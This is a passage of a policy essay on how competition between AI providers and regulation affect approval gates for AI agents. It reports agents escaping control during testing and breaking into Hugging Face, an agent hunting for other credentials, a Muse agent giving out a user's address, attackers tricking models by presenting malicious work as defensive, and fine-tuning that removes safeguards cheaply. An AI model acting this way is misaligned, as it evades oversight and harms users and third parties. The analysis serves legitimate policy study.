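|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the firm only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the provider, 1.2 for the firm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the provider invests in safety because the firm would otherwise sell a less safe product that earned less. Once the law requires the firm to reach 0.9, the provider can spend nothing on safety and leave it all to the firm. The firm complies because it still makes a small profit, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum, so final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

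When standards apply to both companies, the provider can't leave all the work to the firm. In the last row of the table, safety rises and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each wanted the other to invest more, and the rule requires both to do so.

For example, a law might require the invoicing firm to have a person approve its agent's database writes, without requiring anything of the agent's provider. The provider might then spend less on automated review, since its customers would have to check those writes anyway. If tired employees did the checking, the firm could comply with the law and still have more accidents.

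Tsoy did not find this effect. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce investment, though very strict ones could lead firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which treats costs more simply and has no direct competition between firms. So we shouldn't assume that every weak rule backfires. Laufer and colleagues also assume strict penalties for breaking the rule, and the calculation above assumes that safer products earn more. Neither paper's main analysis lets the firm switch to a competing provider or an open-weight model, so neither can establish how far competition between providers would loosen a gate.

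### Automated review as a competitive move

Cursor and Anthropic both made automated review a default in mid-2026. If they were giving in to impatient customers, we might expect that they had been losing business and that their new gates catch less than the old ones.

Anthropic's case doesn't fit that pattern well. Claude Code's share of professional developers more than doubled in the first half of 2026, while approval prompts were still its default. In Anthropic's own test, the new gate also stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. And Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the reviewer uses, so it now bears that cost itself. If it had only wanted to remove an annoyance, it could have dropped the prompts and saved the money.

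Commercial motives clearly mattered as well. In its announcement, Anthropic promised longer runs and more output, and said that automated review made its newest models more practical for tasks lasting hours. An agent that runs for hours uses more of what Anthropic sells. The company also continued to let users turn off permission checks. Users who had already chosen another default, including those who skip the checks, got at most one message asking whether they wanted to switch to automated review. Making them switch would have covered the quarter of sessions that start without checks, but it might have driven some of those users to other providers.

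The evidence about Cursor is more mixed. Its share of developers fell from 18% to 12% in the months around the change, so it had a reason to worry about losing customers. But Gomes and McPeak don't mention rivals when they explain the new default. They say that agents need to be productive and that people stop reading repeated prompts. Cursor changed the default only for new users, though existing users could turn on automated review themselves. That might help attract new customers, but it would be an odd way to keep those who were about to leave over prompts. We can't tell whether Cursor's protection became stronger or weaker without knowing how many dangerous actions its reviewer misses.

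OpenAI, a large rival, was able to keep its default for at least some weeks after Anthropic changed its own. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "permissions"), a guide to its desktop app and coding agent, still recommended that users start with the mode that asks for approval. In that mode the agent can edit files in its workspace and run routine commands, but it asks before it uses the internet or reaches beyond the workspace. Desktop app users who wanted automated review had to enable it in the settings. However, OpenAI's mode already allowed far more actions without approval than Claude Code originally did.

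### Agents that start work by themselves

Competition may have affected what providers let agents do more than it affected approval prompts. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced Dots, agents that also work in the background. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

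Both companies kept gates on sensitive actions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. Meta executives told Axios that they wanted to avoid asking about every small action because people would start approving by reflex. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that when Muse reached the UK in November, Meta still required separate approval for each purchase, even from a shop the user had already connected. At launch, Dots could use only read-only tools when they started background research on their own, and users could add rules that required approval for an action or blocked it.

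These were new products, so neither company removed an approval requirement that earlier users of the same agent had relied on. But people now give agents access to their email, shopping and calendars, and the agents can suggest or begin work that nobody requested. More actions mean more chances of a mistake, even if each is as well guarded as before. Both companies ask before spending the user's money, so neither seems to expect that prompt to drive away many customers, and most people probably want to be asked before a purchase.

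Agents can cause harm through actions that the obvious approval checks don't cover. In an early incident, a Muse user reported that the agent had negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that someone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used those he had already given it. Meta's two standard examples of a sensitive action are sending an email and making a purchase. A message to a buyer may not count as either, even though it can reveal where the user lives.

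Some users ask for fewer prompts. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that ChatGPT required confirmation every time it updated a page in Notion, a note-taking and planning app. He always approved these updates and wanted to allow them in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now describes a setting that lets low-risk actions through while higher-risk ones may need confirmation. The post alone can't show that OpenAI added the setting to keep customers, but it does show that a complaint about prompts can be a request for a more selective gate, which a provider can grant while still requiring approval for higher-risk actions.

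### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The strongest evidence that competition pushes providers to loosen gates concerns a different kind of precaution. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, originally set out capability levels and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment.

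Anthropic gave competition as a reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It warned that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive also told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

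The executive's remark is about how a pause would hurt Anthropic, while the company's official explanation is about total harm. The official explanation resembles the displacement claim, with developers in place of users. Whether it is right depends on how much ground a pausing company would lose, how much more dangerous its rivals are, and how much harm the pause would prevent. A pause might also give other companies a reason to slow down, which would make a pause more useful than the explanation suggests.

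Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for risk reports and external review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic therefore did not abandon the whole policy, but it gave up the part that could have hurt it the most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Wall Street Journal's attribution of the change to competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong. He added that many outside observers believed Anthropic had broken its word.

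The episode shows that a leading provider will drop a costly safety commitment when its rivals have not made the same one. It is much weaker evidence about approval prompts, because a pause could hold back every future model a company sells, while a prompt before a database write takes a few seconds and may even reassure the customer. In the two-provider game, S would be very large for a pause and small for a well-chosen prompt.

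### Does a damaged reputation cost anything?

In November 2026, a broad group of critics attacked Anthropic's record in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, as well as people who usually oppose limits on AI, such as Guillaume Verdon. Some have a commercial interest, including Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the campaign and published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) on 18 November, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

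The sale went ahead the next day and raised a record of more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement evidently did not frighten investors away, but one day was hardly enough to change such a large transaction, and investors may care less about reputation than customers do. A hospital or bank that chose Claude because it trusted Anthropic's promises might not react until its contract comes up for renewal.

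### California's case against OpenAI

Courts can make a provider pay for harm to other people, which would raise K directly. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said it has since strengthened its safeguards.

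According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of a law against unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

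If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. Having to surrender profits could matter even more. In the two-provider game, A loosens its gate to gain $10 million. If a court took that gain away, A would be left with only the $4 million cost of accidents.

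The court has not decided any of this, and the case concerns agents OpenAI was testing rather than an approval prompt it removed for customers. The case may still affect how providers treat gates, because their lawyers now have to consider what a state could do after an accident. A large American company has more to fear from such a suit than someone who anonymously offers a modified open-weight model, so liability could also widen the gap between careful and careless providers.

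### An eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It reported the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and it now runs frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI paused seven months after Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

OpenAI kept competing despite the pause, announcing Dots on 29 September with its existing GPT-6 Astra model. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that less than a day earlier the company had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A provider can evidently bear a delay of days when it has other products to sell, but it might not accept a delay of a year, which is closer to what Anthropic's old commitment might have required. California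 was also investigating OpenAI by then, so the pause may have been partly due to fear of legal action as well as the company's own caution.

### Administrators who set the rules

Corporate customers give providers another reason to keep gates. The programmer at the invoicing firm may want fewer approval prompts, but her employer has to explain any accident to its customers. If the employer chooses the agent, a provider that loosens its gates could lose the account.

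Providers have responded by giving administrators controls. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the default mode for a whole organisation or turn automated review off. In ChatGPT, members of employer-managed workspaces can't choose to always allow an app's actions. Providers can therefore offer individuals a looser default and companies a stricter one, so the pressure to loosen gates need not affect every customer.

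Administrators don't always choose more prompts, though. At Garner Health, they made automated review the default for all 550 employees, partly to stop maintaining lists of permitted commands by hand. Corporate buyers seem to want a say in how approvals work, and some use it to reduce interruptions.

Their caution also hasn't delayed looser defaults for long. Dots were off by default for Enterprise customers when OpenAI announced them on 29 September. By 2 December they were on by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Anthropic similarly left Enterprise customers out of its August change but planned to include them later, after notifying their administrators. Defaults matter most in firms where nobody changes them, and a small invoicing firm may have nobody assigned to read such a notice.

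### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking skills

Developers of open-weight models can also tighten their safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking.

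This safeguard suits an open-weight model because it doesn't depend on the developer's continuing control. Someone who downloads Kimi can remove an approval prompt from the scaffold in minutes, but would have to train the model further to add the missing knowledge. If users move to less careful providers, limiting the model's hacking skill could reduce the danger from deliberate attacks, but it would do little to prevent accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong table.

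Moonshot does not seem to have lost its position by weakening its model's ability to attack networks. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But few customers need an agent with that ability, so Moonshot gave up little business. Security teams like Hugging Face's are the most likely to miss it.

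## Can common rules and supervised access limit displacement?

A provider that requires approval when its competitors don't may lose customers to them. A law that imposed the same requirement on providers would remove that risk among those it covered. Supervised access could help providers keep users who have a good reason to want fewer restrictions. The owner of a database or bank account can also set their own approval rule, which applies whichever agent the user chooses.

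### One rule for every hosted provider

In the game with two providers, A gained by dropping its approval prompt because some of B's customers switched. If a law requires both to keep the prompt, A can win those customers only by breaking the law. A would gain $10 million and pay $4 million for accidents, so an expected penalty of more than $6 million would deter it. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $30 million.

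A common rule works less well if it leaves some agents out. Suppose 100 similar firms average one accident each a year, and their provider adds an approval requirement that prevents 60% of accidents. Ten firms leave. Seven switch to another hosted provider and have accidents at twice the original rate. The other three run an open-weight model themselves and have accidents at ten times the original rate. The 90 firms that stay have 36 accidents a year, the seven have 14 and the three have 30, for a total of 80.

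If a law requires the same gate at all hosted providers and the seven firms stay where they are, the total falls to about 69. But if two of the seven run their own agents instead, it rises to 88, even though only five firms have left. State age-check laws had a similar weakness, because many visitors moved to adult websites that did not comply. The law might still prevent more harm overall, because it would also protect the other providers' existing customers, whom this example leaves out.

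### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a common rule about supervising agents. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to override or stop the system and to notice automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Act requires more oversight as a system's risks and autonomy increase.

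The duty was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

The duty would probably not cover the invoicing firm's coding agent, because correcting tax rates is not on the list, but it would cover an agent that screened the firm's job applicants. The firm couldn't avoid the duty by switching to an open-weight model, because the duty depends on what the system is for. Article 14 doesn't require approval prompts, however. A trained supervisor with a stop button might satisfy it in many cases, but stopping an agent wouldn't restore a table it had already emptied.

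The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines of that size could easily outweigh the profit from loosening approval requirements. But these rules apply to models, and whether an agent may write to a database usually depends on the scaffold and the customer's settings.

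The strictest model rules also miss many of the agents that users might move to. As Santana Gomes explains, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and models small enough to run on a user's own machine may fall below that. Someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, which under the Commission's guidelines depends largely on how much computing it used. Yet removing safeguards takes very little computing. Santana Gomes cites a 2024 experiment that weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but customers could train it further through OpenAI's own service, so closed models can have this weakness too.

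### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models but had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | How it would control models | Closest it comes to an agent's permissions |
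|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check them, with no binding federal safety standards | Developers' handling of catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | Approval of the model as a whole |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test against official standards | Required levels of human oversight in AI development |

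None of these would require the invoicing firm's agent to ask before it changed the tax table. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerned much larger harms. It defined a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An accident that cost the firm $1 million would be a thousandth of the dollar threshold. An earlier draft also left most businesses that use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

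*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add language on containing AI systems to the bill after the Hugging Face break-in. Containment is closer to an agent's permissions, since it determines which systems the agent can reach. But the break-in that prompted the proposal happened during a developer's own testing, and a rule for test environments wouldn't cover the tools a customer later connects.

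The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. For example, an agent inside an AI company might have to get a researcher's approval before starting a training run. This approval requirement would apply to AI companies rather than their customers.

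The bill's liability rule could affect customers more. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A provider that pays for more of the damage has more reason to keep its approval gates, and it can choose the ones that work best. If the firm's agent corrupted the tax table, the customers who received wrong invoices might count as third parties, but the firm might not, because it chose to use the agent.

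The rule might also take effect late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not apply for the first 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The bill has only one Republican backer so far.

It would also leave room for differences between states. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A provider might respond to a stricter state by applying that state's rules everywhere, or by leaving the state, as Pornhub did in most of the states that required age checks.

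### An agreement on capability

AI companies could also agree on limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would revise these limits over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

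Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.

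Both were discussing how capable models should become, not which actions need approval. A model within the agreed limit could still have write access to the invoicing firm's database. But Kaplan's worry about gaming would also apply to an agreement on gates. If companies agreed on a minimum number of approval prompts, a provider could comply by asking about harmless file edits and still let the agent delete everything in a database table. A test of how many dangerous actions the gate stops would be harder to game if the companies did not know the test actions in advance.

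### OpenAI admits Hugging Face

Even a well-designed restriction will obstruct some people doing legitimate work. Soni and Singh reported on 22 July that OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for vetted defenders the week after Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model. The programme may keep later work with OpenAI, but Hugging Face was admitted too late for the job it had already moved.

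Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that American providers should replace uniform refusals with controlled access for different users. A provider could also vary its approval prompts by user. For instance, it might let a vetted firm run agents overnight without prompts if the firm used a sandbox and kept logs that the provider could inspect.

Such a programme also relaxes the gate for some people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a user of the provider's agent causes 1 unit of harm with no safeguards and 0.4 units with the gate on, while a user who leaves causes 3 units with another agent. Suppose also that a vetted user, with logs and a sandbox but no prompts, causes 0.7 units. Admitting someone who would have left then reduces harm by 2.3 units, while admitting someone who would have stayed increases it by 0.3. The programme reduces total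 harm if more than about 12% of the people it admits would otherwise have left.

A few malicious members could change that calculation. Soni and Singh note that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting the work as defensive. Providers therefore need to check who an applicant is and can't rely on the applicant's account of the task.

### What supervised access can and can't retain

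Santana Gomes, writing in April 2026, expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to push demand to unapproved tools, foreign providers and illegal supply chains. If people can use a monitored cloud service, perhaps at a subsidised price, he expects more activity to stay where auditors can examine it. People who want to avoid oversight would still leave.

Santana Gomes draws part of his evidence from US export controls on AI chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers will evade a ban when the goods are valuable enough. It doesn't show how many would have accepted supervised access instead, and Santana Gomes doesn't directly compare the two policies. Gartner's 2026 survey of employees also suggests that an approved alternative doesn't keep all activity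 under supervision.

Access programmes can also leave out people who would gladly accept supervision. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the episode by demanding more powerful models for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones". OpenAI had strong reasons to admit Hugging Face quickly, because the company was well known and OpenAI's own agents had attacked it. The invoicing firm might have no security team and no contact at OpenAI. If someone broke into its systems on a Saturday, an answer on Monday would be little help. The firm could apply in advance, but few small firms are likely to think of that.

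Location can exclude people too. Santana Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the processors that AI models run on. A hospital elsewhere might have to send patients' data abroad to use a supervised service, and the law might not allow that. The hospital could run a small open-weight model on its own computers without sending the data abroad.

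Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models. A faster application process would reduce that disadvantage for firms a provider can identify, but it would help less for independent researchers who can't easily prove what they do for a living.

Santana Gomes would prefer to build controls into chips, which could reach people who run their own models. He suggests starting with signed records of large training runs, protection against unauthorised copying of the most capable models, and regular compliance checks. These measures would show regulators who trains and runs powerful models, but would not limit an agent's access to email or a database. Chips already in use would stay outside the system for years. He also warns that overly detailed rules would create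 false alarms and costs, which would push users towards ungoverned alternatives.

### An approval rule in the database

The invoicing firm can protect the tax table without relying on its AI provider. It can make the agent's database account read-only, so the agent has to put each proposed change in a queue. An employee with a separate account sees the old rate, the new rate and the number of invoices affected, and decides whether to accept the change. If she does, the database makes exactly that change.

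Suppose the programmer gets tired of Claude Code's prompts and installs an open-weight model in a scaffold that never asks for approval. The new agent finds the wrong rates and tries to overwrite them. The database rejects the command because the agent's account is read-only, so the agent has to use the queue, just as Claude did. The tax table is still protected, although the firm has lost its old provider's monitoring and automated review, and the agent may delete files on the programmer's computer.

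Many banks already require this kind of approval. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires them to verify a customer in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone, before an online payment. The confirmation must be specific to the amount and the recipient. Banks may skip it for some small payments and for recipients the customer has marked as trusted. An agent can prepare the firm's payment to a supplier, but a person still has to confirm it, unless the agent controls both the password and the phone.

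Gates like these can limit the harm from displacement even if they don't stop anyone from leaving. In the earlier example, the ten of 100 firms that moved to agents ten times as dangerous had 100 of the 136 accidents. If database owners, banks and websites prevented half of those 100, the total would be 86, even if their gates prevented no additional accidents among the firms that stayed.

The owner of a database also has a stronger reason than the AI provider to protect it, because the owner has to restore the records and explain the loss to customers. An online shop has a weaker incentive, because some buyers will go elsewhere if it asks for an extra confirmation before each purchase. Competition can therefore weaken these checks too.

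Moving the approval step into the database doesn't make approvers read more carefully, and a request at 1 a.m. still has to wait. The firm also has to keep the approving account's password away from the agent. If an agent went looking for other credentials, as one did at Anthropic, and found an administrator's password, its read-only account would give little protection.

### Harms that owners cannot stop

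No outside owner can require approval when an agent uses only its operator's own property. If a programmer lets an agent rearrange files on her own laptop, she alone decides whether it needs her approval. An honest user mainly risks damaging her own work. But an attacker can have an agent write malware on his own server, and nobody else has to approve anything until he uses it against someone.

Some harmful work doesn't need an account. An agent can collect public information about where a person lives and when she is away from home. It can also search published software for weaknesses and use them to get around a system's login, so the owner's approval rule never applies. The owner then depends on ordinary security, such as fixing known flaws and monitoring the network.

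Read access creates another gap. The invoicing firm's agent has to read customers' records to find the bug. A read-only account prevents it from changing them but not from copying them into a message. The firm can block outgoing connections from its own machines, but that won't help if the programmer has already downloaded the records to a laptop at home.

Even when several owners require approval, each may see only part of what is happening. A bank can ask the firm to confirm a payment to a new supplier, but it doesn't see the forged email that led the agent to prepare it. An employee at the firm who has seen only the agent's summary may then confirm the payment.

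Sellers of physical materials can provide a further check against some of the gravest harms. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) names vendors of fertiliser, which can be used in explosives, and synthetic biology companies among those who can limit access to the ingredients of weapons. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order no matter which AI model designed it. This only works if other sellers refuse too, so these companies may need a common rule of their own.

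### Do restrictions entrench a few large firms?

AI Frontiers' article argues that precaution can leave users dependent on a few companies, a result it calls "digital feudalism". A company that keeps its model closed can monitor customers and suspend accounts, so it can comply with licensing and liability rules fairly easily. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control after release and may be liable for what strangers do with the model. If that discourages open releases, the public loses models that outsiders can inspect for hidden faults, adapt to specialised work and run without sending private data to the developer.

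Fixed compliance costs can have the same effect. Suppose following a rule costs every provider $5 million a year. A provider with a million customers would pay $5 per customer, while one with 20,000 would pay $250, more than the $200 annual profit per customer assumed in the two-provider game. The small provider would have to close or raise its prices sharply.

Lawmakers can exempt small providers and cheaper models, but users who dislike the rule can then switch to them. Another objection, raised in AI Frontiers, is that such exemptions expose open developers to a sudden increase in legal requirements once their models pass the threshold. Public money for testing, or a standard reviewer that small providers could use for free, would reduce the cost without creating exempt options for users to switch to.

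The concentration objection is strongest against rules for developers, such as the licences in the MONITOR Act. It is much weaker against the EU's duty for high-risk uses, which applies to both closed and open models, although a small company may still struggle with the paperwork. The objection does not apply to a read-only database account, which gives a large provider no advantage.

The article itself accepts that monitoring and access limits at closed providers measurably reduce some risks, and it would allow independent testing before release. It argues that governments should restrict open models only when the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures can't reduce it. By that standard, a firm should try to protect its own database before anyone restricts the models it may use.

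Some of the article's evidence is out of date, though. In August 2025 it said that even the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage. Since then, agents have broken into Hugging Face, and the open-weight Kimi K3 has completed an attack on a simulated company network. Both strengthen the case for precautions against cyberattacks, but they don't show that a licence would work better than other safeguards.

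Defenders of restrictions can also reply that not every relaxation is justified just because a laxer agent is available elsewhere. Kothari made a similar point about the Hugging Face case, telling Reuters that guardrails were giving rivals an opening but that the answer was "not simply to remove them". A provider that drops a restriction to keep users who would otherwise leave also removes protection from everyone who would have stayed. This argument is stronger for automated review than for asking before every command, because constant prompts give the users who stay much less protection.
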